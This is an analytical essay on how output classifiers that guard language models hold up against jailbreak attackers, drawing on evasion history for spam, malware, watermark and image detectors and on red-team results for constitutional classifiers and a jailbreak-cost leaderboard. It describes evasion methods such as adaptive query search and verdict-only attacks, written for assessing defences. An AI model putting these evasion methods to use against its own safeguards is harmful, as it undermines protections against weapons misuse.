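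If the probability changes from one try to the next, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate how small risks add up over many queries to a language model. Suppose a classifier learns from the attempts it blocks, so that p starts at 0.001 and halves after every 100 tries. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then about 18%. Real retraining might be much less effective. But against a fixed classifier, the thousandth try is as likely to work as the first, so the chance of at least one success approaches certainty as the attacker keeps trying.

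The simple formula can badly overstate the danger when it uses an average p for many different requests. Suppose half of an attacker's requests have p = 0.01 and the other half have p = 0.00001. The average is about 0.005, so the formula predicts that 99% of requests will succeed within 1,000 tries. Only about 50% actually will, because nearly all the easy requests succeed and nearly all the hard ones fail. With 10,000 tries, the share rises only to about 55%.

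Real data look like a smoother version of this example. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. The failure rate for each request fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests usually fell much more slowly, because attempts on a few requests with a tiny p kept failing for a very long time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modelled this spread of probabilities. It used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Both papers studied the language models' own safeguards, not output classifiers, so the same arithmetic applies to classifiers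 but the papers' figures for p do not.

A test that allows only one try per request can therefore look much more reassuring than it should. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any special attack, and gave at least one harmful answer to about 42% of the requests. If every request had the same p, p would be about 0.5%. But the same result could come from 21 requests that succeed often and 29 that never do, so the paper warns against estimating p from such a figure.

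### Reusing a miss

An attacker who finds a way past a fixed classifier can keep using it until the classifier changes. If it takes 1,000 tries to find a way of asking that then works for 200 other requests, the search averages 5 tries per request, and fewer if the attacker shares the method. This is why developers worry more about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, than about single harmful answers obtained by luck.

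However, an attacker who reuses a prompt may not get the same response. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes attacks that succeed at least once in k tries from those that succeed every time, which is a much stricter standard. A prompt that works 60% of the time has an 8% chance of working five times in a row. This unreliability is an inconvenience for most attackers, because they need only one good answer to each question and such a prompt produces one in fewer than two tries on average. It matters more for a long task in which every step has to succeed.

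Randomizing the classifier's verdicts would not solve the problem. If the classifier sometimes allowed a text that it usually blocked, an attacker could get the model to produce that text repeatedly until it was allowed. A change to the classifier helps the defender when it permanently removes a miss, or at least makes the next one as hard to find as the first.

### From spam to language models

An output classifier is a harder target than the filters in the theorems, mainly because the attacker does not write the text it classifies. Nelson and colleagues let their attacker query any point in the feature space, but acknowledge that a real spammer can only send real emails, and that finding an email with a given set of features is generally difficult. An attacker facing an output classifier must also get the model to write the text, and may fail.

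Language is also discrete. An attacker can't delete a fraction of a word, so a binary search soon runs out of texts to test. When features can only be present or absent, Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a particular feature of a linear classifier ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the attacker doesn't need to know which features matter. If all changes count equally, polynomially many queries are enough to find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In Lowd and Meek's trials on word-based spam filters, the attacks usually did better than that.

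Some discrete classifiers resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek's example is a filter that allows exactly two messages. An attacker who knows the worse one can find the better one only by luck or by trying exponentially many possibilities. No email provider could use such a filter, but it shows that the theorems can't extend to every classifier.

There is also no reason to expect the boundary of a large neural network to be convex. Without convexity, an attacker can't be sure that the message they have found is nearly as close to what they wanted as an allowed message can be. They can still find one that passes, because the verdict must change somewhere along any series of texts that leads from a blocked one to an allowed one, but the text may be useless by then. An irregular boundary can also leave pockets of allowed texts deep inside the blocked region, closer to what the attacker originally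 wanted.

The assumption of independent tries is probably the least realistic, because variants of one trick tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose that 1,000 variants with p = 0.001 belong to 10 groups of 100, and that each group passes or fails as a whole. The attacker then has 10 independent chances rather than 1,000, and the probability of a pass drops from 63% to 1%. Dependence can also favour the attacker, since someone who learns from each failure should do better than someone who guesses afresh. The formula shows how quickly small probabilities accumulate, but it can't reliably predict how long a particular attacker will take.

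### How much a verdict reveals

How much an attacker can learn from failures depends on how predictable the verdicts are. If the classifier allows a fraction p of the attacker's tries, each verdict carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This comes to one full bit when a try is equally likely to pass or fail. When one try in a million passes, it comes to about 0.00002 bits, because the attacker already knew that the answer would almost certainly be "blocked".

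The 8 queries in the toy search identified one of 256 small intervals, which takes 8 bits of information. At about 0.00002 bits per verdict, gathering 8 bits would take at least 370,000 queries. Against a classifier this strong, a naive attacker learns almost nothing from each failure and has to keep trying until one attempt passes by luck, which takes a million tries on average. This protects against most people, who will give up long before then.

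The figure of 0.00002 bits depends on the attacker's queries as much as on the classifier. A spammer who only sends the toy filter messages with a and b both above 2 learns nothing, because the filter blocks every one. A spammer who tests the same filter at values of a near 4/3 gets close to a full bit from each verdict. Attackers can also get allowed texts whenever they like by asking the model something innocent, but they lack a good way to reach the boundary at a point where the text is still harmful.

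Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose as a general rule that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries to reduce the chance of failure to ε, where I is the information gained from the best possible query. The formula cannot be right in every case, because one reliable answer settles a yes-or-no question, while the formula gives a minimum of 7 for ε = 1%. Their experiments did not involve output classifiers, but the results with seven language models did match the formula's main implication, that halving the information leaked roughly doubles the number of queries. Attackers who adapted to each response followed this pattern closely, while those who worked through a fixed set of queries needed far more and did not follow it.

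A low success rate among naive attackers is therefore weak evidence about adaptive ones, who look for the queries that reveal the most. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an automated attack had succeeded against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers when its only feedback was whether the system blocked each input. To rule out such attacks in advance, a developer would need an upper limit on how much the best possible query could reveal. Kaneko and Baldwin's method does not provide one, because it gives only lower limits on how much information a system leaks.

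## What happened to earlier detectors

Engineers isolated detectors from attackers long before chatbots existed. They built detectors for watermarks, break-ins, spam, malicious files and doctored images, and usually left them unchanged while attackers tried to evade them. All of these detectors classified material that the attacker submitted directly, as input classifiers do. The attackers varied considerably in what they knew and what feedback they got, so we can see how much protection isolation gave.

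### Watermark detectors in sealed boxes

In the 1990s, electronics companies were designing recorders that would not copy protected films and music. The publisher would add a watermark, a pattern too faint to notice, and a detector in each recorder would check for it. Since every customer would own a detector, the manufacturers meant to seal it in a tamperproof box so that nobody could read the pattern or the threshold. Such a detector is isolated in almost the strictest sense, and it is more or less fixed because a publisher can't change the watermark on discs it has already sold.

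The calculation inside the box can be very simple. Suppose an image has N pixels with brightness q₁ to q_N, and the secret pattern assigns each pixel a value w of +1 or −1. The detector computes

y = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_N q_N

and reports a watermark if y exceeds the threshold. This is a linear classifier whose weights are the secret pattern, and linear classifiers are the easiest kind to evade by repeated trials.

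A Philips patent, *Device for optically scanning a record carrier*, reported that sealing the detector in a box did not keep the watermark safe. An attacker who saw only the detector's yes-or-no answers could still remove the watermark and leave the image looking nearly the same. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, found that each test reveals up to one bit of information about the watermark. The attacker starts out knowing nothing about the pattern, but owns the device and can run tests at home for hours without anyone noticing.

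The inventors responded by making the answers less informative. Their improved detector gives a random answer when the score falls in a band just below the threshold, so small changes to an image no longer give the attacker reliable feedback. An attacker could defeat purely random answers by submitting one image a hundred times and counting the results. The inventors therefore derived the random number from the image itself, so that the same image always gets the same answer. They expected the new design to increase the attacker's work by several orders of magnitude but to give some wrong answers inside the band.

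Making the attacker do more work is useful, but attackers could run unlimited tests for free. The device hid the watermark's pattern from inspection, but its verdicts revealed the pattern to anyone who ran enough tests. In 2006, the technology blog Freedom to Tinker still advised that someone with access to a detecting device can usually defeat a watermark.

### An intrusion detector the attacker could copy

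Attackers can sometimes evade a detector without seeing its verdicts. An intrusion detection system raises an alarm when a program behaves as if someone has taken control of it. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied one called pH, which watches the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. During a training period, pH stores every sequence of six consecutive requests it sees. Afterward, it treats any sequence it hasn't stored as suspicious.

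Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knew how pH worked and roughly what its database contained. They thought this was realistic because the source code of a popular product tends to leak and two machines running the same software behave much alike. An attacker with this knowledge can test every plan on a private copy and attack the real target only once, so the target's owner sees no failed attempts and limiting the number of tries would not help.

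They also stated exactly when evasion is possible. Let A be the set of request sequences that the detector allows, and M the set of sequences that would achieve the attacker's purpose. A successful attack exists if and only if

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

that is, if at least one sequence belongs to both sets. The same condition applies to an output classifier, with responses in place of request sequences. For pH, both sets had a simple enough structure for a program to search their overlap in less than a second. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, so its developers cannot show that the overlap is empty and its attackers have to look for a member of it by trial.

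The researchers took an existing break-in script for a file server, which pH detected, and looked for a version that pH would allow. Their first search found nothing because the script relied on three requests that the server never made in normal use. pH's narrow definition of normal behaviour forced them to remove those requests from the attack and accept a somewhat different kind of damage. After a few hours, they had a version that would raise no alarms.

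Wagner and Soto acknowledged that their testing was limited. They checked the new sequence against the stored database but never ran the finished attack on a protected machine, and they tried only one script against one program and one detector. They concluded that the risk was real but that they could not say how large it was.

Wagner and Soto advised designers to record more detail, such as which file a program opens as well as the fact that it opens one, and some later detectors did. They also recommended that every paper proposing a new detector analyse how an attacker might evade it, because "it is not enough to merely protect against today's attacks". Cryptographers already trusted a cipher only after skilled people had tried to break it, whereas papers on intrusion detection usually reported how many current attacks a system caught.

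### Spam filters with and without feedback

Early statistical spam filters worked well until spammers adapted by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described this contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and rewards. The spammer gains ΔU from getting a message delivered, and pays W(x, x′) to change the original message x into a disguised version x′. A rational spammer makes the change only if

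W(x, x′) < ΔU

and picks the cheapest x′ that the filter allows. The spammer in this game knows the filter completely and needs no feedback from it.

One experiment tested a naive Bayes spam filter, which scores a message by adding up how much more often each of its words appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter missed 94 of 481 unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

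Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that expects tampering. An ordinary filter asks how likely a spammer would be to write the message x′. Theirs asks how likely a spammer would be to write any message that the best strategy would turn into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would change into x′

A message that the spammer would leave alone counts as being changed into itself. This filter missed 93 of the 481 messages with added words, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed before the tampering, and its false alarms fell from two to none. It recovered less against synonyms, missing 164 messages.

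These results depend on the defender knowing what the spammer will do and the spammer not knowing that the filter has changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer used in one round counted as signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then learned to treat them as harmless, and the spammer used them again.

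A real spammer usually knows much less about the filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how much that ignorance protects the filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy training sets the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered.

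| Spammer's feedback | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| A few thousand test messages | 59 (3,083 tests) | 20 (4,262 tests) |
| Over 60,000 test messages | 29 (61,982 tests) | 9 (68,987 tests) |

Without feedback, adding 150 words or fewer was enough to get spam past either filter. With feedback from test messages, 30 words were enough. Spammers who didn't know the filter therefore had to add more words, but feedback removed most of that disadvantage.

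The figures in the top row slightly overstate how well an uninformed spammer would do. Lowd and Meek derived word lists from four collections of English text and reported the best result for each filter, but a spammer without feedback could not know which list would work best. The list that worked best against naive Bayes was the worst of the four against maximum entropy, where it would have taken 735 words. Adding random dictionary words even made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried it.

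The maximum entropy filter did better on the usual measure, missing 31% fewer spam messages than the other filter in ordinary mail at the same rate of false alarms. But a spammer with feedback needed far fewer words to get past it, so a company that compared the two filters on stored mail would have chosen the one that was easier to evade. The maximum entropy filter was accurate partly because it gave very large weights to a small number of words, which were also the words a spammer most wanted to find.

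Lowd and Meek considered several responses and found only frequent retraining effective. They doubted that inconsistent answers from the filter would help much, since a spammer could send more test messages and average the results. In a separate trial, attacks that added up to 100 words per message reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 99.9%, depending on the filter and the attack. After retraining on tampered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

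That trial tested the retrained filters against the same word lists that had supplied the new training data. It showed that a filter can recover from an attack it has seen, but it did not let the spammer look for a new list. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that they only assumed and hoped that a provider could retrain its filter before spammers found another list.

### Malware classifiers that had passed their tests

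By the 2010s, researchers were reporting very high accuracy for classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. One of them, Hidost, was more than 99.9% accurate. Its designers also tried to evade it with what they called the strongest conceivable attack of its kind, which raised the number of malicious files it missed from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, tested Hidost and another classifier, PDFrate, with an automated search that altered malicious files and checked that they still worked as malware. For each of 500 files, the search found a version that got past Hidost and one that got past PDFrate. It took about two days for Hidost and less than six for PDFrate on one desktop computer.

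The attacker in this experiment did not know the classifiers' parameters and had only a rough idea of which features they used, but the search received the score for each altered file as well as the verdict. Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the scores might make their method infeasible. However, an attack that others published in 2017 got all 500 files past both classifiers without using scores.

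Hidost's designers assumed that an attacker could add material to a file but not remove any, because removing it would probably break the malware. They tested Hidost only against the attack they had thought of. Xu and colleagues allowed both additions and removals, but 761 of the 2,859 files they produced that evaded Hidost contained only additions, so the classifier failed even under its designers' restriction.

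Both classifiers relied on features that had little to do with what makes a file dangerous. PDFrate, for instance, had learned that malicious files rarely contain fonts. This was true of its training data because malware authors seldom include readable text, but an author who learns of the pattern can add fonts. Hidost also did badly on files that nobody had disguised, recognising only 502 of the 1,384 malicious files that Xu and colleagues considered for the experiment. They had repackaged the files beforehand, which may have contributed.

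Of the 500 malicious files, 388 had a version that the search had developed against Hidost and that PDFrate also allowed. An attacker with no access to PDFrate could therefore still have defeated it most of the time. Only two files had a version developed against PDFrate that Hidost also allowed, so a classifier's exposure to this kind of transfer depends a great deal on which other classifier the attacker practises on.

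The closest thing to a field test was on Gmail's malware scanner, whose parameters and scores are not public. *Classifiers Under Attack* (Evans, 2017) reported that 179 of 380 altered files (47%) still got past it. That rate is far below 100%, and perhaps gives a fairer picture of how much protection comes from keeping those details private.

Retraining worked less well here than it had with spam. When the researchers retrained a later version of Hidost on the files that had evaded it, the new classifier was harder to evade but raised false alarms on 30% of a standard set of harmless files. A second round increased this to 53%. Adding many more harmless files to the training data lowered the evasion rate to 11% and the false-alarm rate to 7%, which is still far too high for a mail service.

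### Image classifiers and adaptive evaluation

Researchers studying image classifiers turned Wagner and Soto's advice into a standard for testing. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. Between about 2015 and 2020, researchers proposed dozens of ways to detect such images or make classifiers resist them, and many reported excellent results.

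In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten of the detectors and defeated them all with attacks designed for each one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the calculations that standard attacks use, without removing the classifier's mistakes. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

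By then researchers knew they should test their own defences against adaptive attacks, and most said they had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues examined thirteen defences that had been tested this way and got past all of them. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that had worked against an earlier defence, or adjusted it only slightly, when breaking the new defence required a different approach.

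The attackers in these three papers normally had full access to the classifier's parameters, and none of the defences was isolated. The results are therefore not evidence about isolation, but they do affect how to interpret a good test result. A test on stored attacks measures average performance on examples that people chose before the defence existed, whereas an adaptive attacker chooses examples after studying the defence. A classifier can therefore do very well on the test and very badly against an adaptive attacker, as Hidost did.

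Adaptive tests are limited because a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Xu and colleagues pointed out that a successful automated attack is a clear sign that a classifier is not robust, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor and a cleverer person would succeed. Hidost's designers and the teams behind the thirteen image defences had all looked for weaknesses and found few. A developer's failure to break its own classifier is stronger evidence of robustness, though never proof, if the people trying were skilled, independent and had plenty of time.

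### How far the history carries over

The published record probably makes detectors look weaker than they are, because researchers seldom write papers about failed attacks and choose their targets partly for convenience. Wagner and Soto studied pH because it was the only system of its kind whose full source code they could get, and Xu and colleagues picked two classifiers with open-source versions. These cases don't show what share of all detectors a determined attacker could defeat. However, attackers defeated the watermark detectors, which were sealed and showed outsiders only their verdicts, so those conditions alone don't make a detector safe.

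Laboratory attackers also faced fewer obstacles than many real ones would. Xu and colleagues ran their own copies of the classifiers to avoid burdening live services with thousands of files, so nobody could block their account. Nelson and colleagues deliberately ignored in their theory of evasion whether the attacker's queries would look suspicious, though they expected that many real attackers would have to consider this. Real attackers must also weigh the expense of queries against the likely return. Lowd and Meek estimated that a spammer with 10 million emails to deliver could reasonably send 100,000 test messages, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts. A company that can make each query expensive or risky is better able to resist these attacks than the maker of a recorder that the attacker can test at home.

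The features that the old detectors used may be a more important difference. An attacker could add 100 innocent words to the end of an advertisement, or fonts to a malicious file, and change the features the detector relied on without changing the effect on the victim. Xu and colleagues concluded that a robust classifier would need deeper features, which an attacker could not change without spoiling the attack. A language model that scores a response by its meaning comes much closer to this than a list of word weights does, and an attacker may have to make the response harder to understand or less accurate to lower its score.

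This is a good reason to expect modern output classifiers to do better than the spam filters of 2005, but not to expect them to be immune to attack. The image classifiers were also neural networks, with features far more complex than word counts, and they still depended on details that no human viewer would have thought relevant. The comparison is not close, though, because the attackers had the image classifiers' parameters.

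Modern classifiers are also at a disadvantage because they are set to raise far fewer false alarms. Lowd and Meek set their filters to raise false alarms on 10% of legitimate mail. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters became easier to evade, because a less strict threshold leaves a smaller gap for the attacker to close. Anthropic calibrates its recent classifiers to refuse about 0.1% of ordinary conversations. This works only because these classifiers separate harmful from harmless text much better than a word-counting filter could.

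Email is still usable even though spammers adapt to evade filters, partly because providers keep updating those filters. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) assumes that a spam classifier gets worse as spammers change tactics. Labelling new data to retrain it is expensive, so the paper presents a group of classifiers that can detect when its performance declines and retrain itself when necessary.

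Providers also judge the sender. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to prove that the messages come from their domain, and to keep the share that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. A spammer who finds the perfect wording still needs a domain with a good record, and loses that record once enough people complain. Email companies publish too little for outsiders to tell how much reading the message, updating the filter and checking the sender's reputation each contribute to their success. But because these filters are updated and use more than the text, their success is poor evidence that a fixed classifier which reads only text would do as well.

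Email is also an easy test, because a missed spam message does little harm. Dalvi and colleagues counted the loss of a legitimate email as between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as letting a spam message through. The filter they designed to withstand tampering still missed 93 of 481 spam messages, nearly one in five, which may be acceptable for an inbox. But when a classifier guards instructions for making a nerve agent, letting them through is worse than blocking a legitimate answer.

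## How constitutional classifiers have held up in tests

Anthropic uses constitutional classifiers to block information for which missing one text in five would be unacceptable, so the company has paid outsiders to attack them. Nearly all of the tests measured a whole system that combined one or more classifiers with the language model's own refusals. Attackers would face the whole system too, but testing it this way makes it hard to tell how much the output classifier contributed.

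### A prototype that nobody fully broke

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an input classifier and an output classifier. They ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

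Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system was designed. For most of the programme, they also told participants which answers in their first submission had passed and let them try once more. A real attacker would get less help, because someone who needs instructions for a weapon usually can't judge whether the instructions are any good.

No participant got the guarded model to answer all ten questions. Of 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, and none contained more than five answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Even with all their reports combined, the best participant got six answers at the stricter standard.

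Partial success might still help an attacker, but Sharma and colleagues argue that it helps much less with a long process. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer this calculation only as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent, and an attacker who already understands some of them needs fewer answers.

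Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the programme (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), though its size is usually given as "over 3,000 hours". The estimate may be too high because it relied partly on participants' own accounts of their time. It works out at about 26 hours per active participant, so the result is good evidence about many people trying for a few days each, but much weaker evidence about a team that works on the problem for months.

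Many of the best reports seem to have exploited the grader more than they defeated the classifiers. Long answers earned points for harmless technical detail, so Sharma and colleagues think they were less useful than their scores implied. If so, the classifiers did better than the raw numbers suggest. But it also means that participants spent some of their effort on winning bounties rather than on getting dangerous help, and they had little reason to improve an attack once it reached half the detail.

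In a follow-up experiment, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the programme's prompts against several set-ups to separate the effects of the system's parts. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of what had got past the input classifier, but these figures measure its performance only as a second check, not alone. The 16% is low because participants had often changed the questions so much that even a model without safety training gave nothing harmful in reply.

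But the prototype was far too strict to sell, so its success left open whether a usable version would hold.

### A usable version, and a week of public attacks

For the usable version, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller input and output classifiers on a constitution about chemical weapons. They first tested it automatically, with thousands of jailbreak attempts on ten questions. A held-out set of 5,681 attempts used techniques absent from the training data, and some of these targeted classifiers specifically. They had already dropped attempts that failed even against an unguarded model. According to Anthropic, 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude with only its safety training, and 4.4% succeeded once the classifiers were added.

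This is a large reduction, and no single technique in the test got answers to all ten questions. But 4.4% of several thousand attempts is still a few hundred successes, and none of the attempts had been revised after a failure. Hidost, the malware classifier, had passed similar tests before anyone attacked it adaptively.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a system with chemical-weapons classifiers online for a week and challenged people to jailbreak it. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question. Its 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on them. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another was a borderline case, partly because the participant had to supply pieces of one answer.

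If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody had passed. The classifiers were no weaker on the sixth day, but participants had had more time to learn about them, and perhaps more reason to, since Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day.

The usable version may have been weaker than the prototype, which had held for two months, but the challenge also gave its participants advantages. They learned quickly from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions by following them. Anthropic also points out that in normal operation it could have investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers, and updated the classifiers when someone found a weakness. However, no participant had more than a week, and a determined attacker can take longer.

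### The production system of January 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounties on the exchange classifiers that replaced this design. The last two systems they tested were a two-stage version, in which a classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a better one, and the production system, which also reads the guarded model's internal activations. As before, an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions.

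| | Two-stage version | Production system |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Average time to find one | 33 hours | 30 hours |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Model under guard | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and none found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the half-detail standard. Unlike the prototype, this system was also usable. In a month of scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any requests, it would have refused one in 2,000.

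According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had made more than half a million queries without producing a jailbreak that answered every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model. The production system received about a third as many queries. Its clean record could mean that its defence is much stronger, or that the same sort of weakness went unnoticed again.

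### Reading one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

The production system's rate looks much better than that of Anthropic's earlier pairing of an input and an output classifier, in which red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. To see how strong this evidence is, suppose that the new system were exactly as weak as the old one. The expected number of vulnerabilities would then be

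198,000 × 13/695,000 ≈ 3.7

If every attempt had the same small, independent chance of uncovering a vulnerability, the number found would follow a Poisson distribution. With a mean of 3.7, the probability of finding none is e^(−3.7), or about 2.5%, and the probability of finding exactly one is 3.7 times that, or about 9%. A system no better than the old one would therefore produce one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. The old rate is estimated from only 13 events, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the figure to about 15%.

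This is mild evidence of an improvement. Most scientific journals would want the figure below 5% before they let anyone call the difference significant.

Even 15% is probably too favourable, because the attempts weren't independent. Participants averaged 114 attempts an hour, so many were probably scripted or small variations on one idea. A good idea can also lead to several vulnerabilities. If the 13 in the old system came from only four unrelated ideas, 198,000 attempts at the same rate would be expected to turn up 1.1 such ideas, and the chance of finding none would be about 32%. The evidence would then hardly distinguish the two systems. A few talented people may also account for most discoveries, in which case the result would depend heavily on whether they joined the later campaign.

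The rules also changed between the campaigns. For the two newer systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants test questions and their grading rubrics. These changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which makes the low count more impressive. But the researchers also replaced half of the questions and cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of them. Participants may have stopped looking for such attacks or reporting them, even though an attack that answers six of eight questions still counts as high-risk. We can't tell whether the changes raised or lowered the count overall.

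There are still good technical reasons to expect the production system to be better, but the red-team counts add less evidence for this than their size suggests.

### Attackers with more skill, or better tools

Expert attacks on other defences had already given reason for caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences.

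The UK AI Security Institute then reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) that an automated attack using only the classifiers' verdicts had found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, with about 660,000 queries and for about $330. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the Institute's help. The Institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it says that so many blocked requests would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. The classifiers it attacked read the user's prompt, so the result does not directly measure how well an output classifier that reads only responses would hold up.

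The $330 covers running the attack but not developing it. If the research had cost $200,000 in salaries (a made-up figure), the first jailbreak would have cost $200,330 and the next about $330. An attacker who got the finished program would pay only about $330, which is presumably why the Institute withheld some of the details and released neither the code nor the jailbreaks.

### A price list for jailbreaks

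In most tests of this kind, one company examines its own product, using its own questions and definitions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran the same test on several companies' models and estimated what it would cost to break each one. They tested complete systems through the companies' paid interfaces, so the results reflect safety training as well as whatever input, output or exchange classifiers each company used.

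The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They drew 1,000 combinations of these techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

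| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 chosen | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The cost estimates are for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time. The attacker tests each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on about a hundred requests to check that it is reliable. Suppose that one combination in 100 is universal, that five in 100 survive the first test, and that each request costs five cents (all made-up figures). Screening 100 combinations takes 800 requests, and confirming the five survivors takes another 475, for a total of about $64. Timm and colleagues also raise the estimated cost when jailbreaks are near-duplicates, because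 ten variants of one idea leave a system less exposed than ten unrelated jailbreaks.

The researchers could not do this calculation for a model with no successes, so they used a statistical limit instead. If three in every 1,000 combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below roughly three in 1,000, which means an attacker drawing at random would need to try more than 300 combinations on average. Converting that number of attempts into money gives the $14,200.

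The figure is therefore a minimum for one method of searching, and the real cost by that method could be far higher. An attacker who searches in some other way could succeed for less. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a good result is not a certificate of safety.

The automated grader may also have hidden some successes, since it missed 23.6% of the responses that human reviewers counted as jailbroken. If its errors were spread evenly, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% standard. This probably doesn't explain the zeros, since reviewers who read 100 responses each from two earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful jailbreaks. But the counts for the weaker models are probably too low.

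Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in either of the two weaker models. A company can evidently protect one domain well and leave the others exposed.

### Why recombining known techniques is a weaker test

FAR.AI's attacker decides in advance what to try, so unlike an adaptive attacker, it can't focus on whatever seems to be working. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive methods because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

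Their own results suggest that choosing the combinations well matters a lot. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The red-teamer relied on general experience and did not tailor the choices to either model. Someone who could also see each model's verdicts and adjust would presumably do better still.

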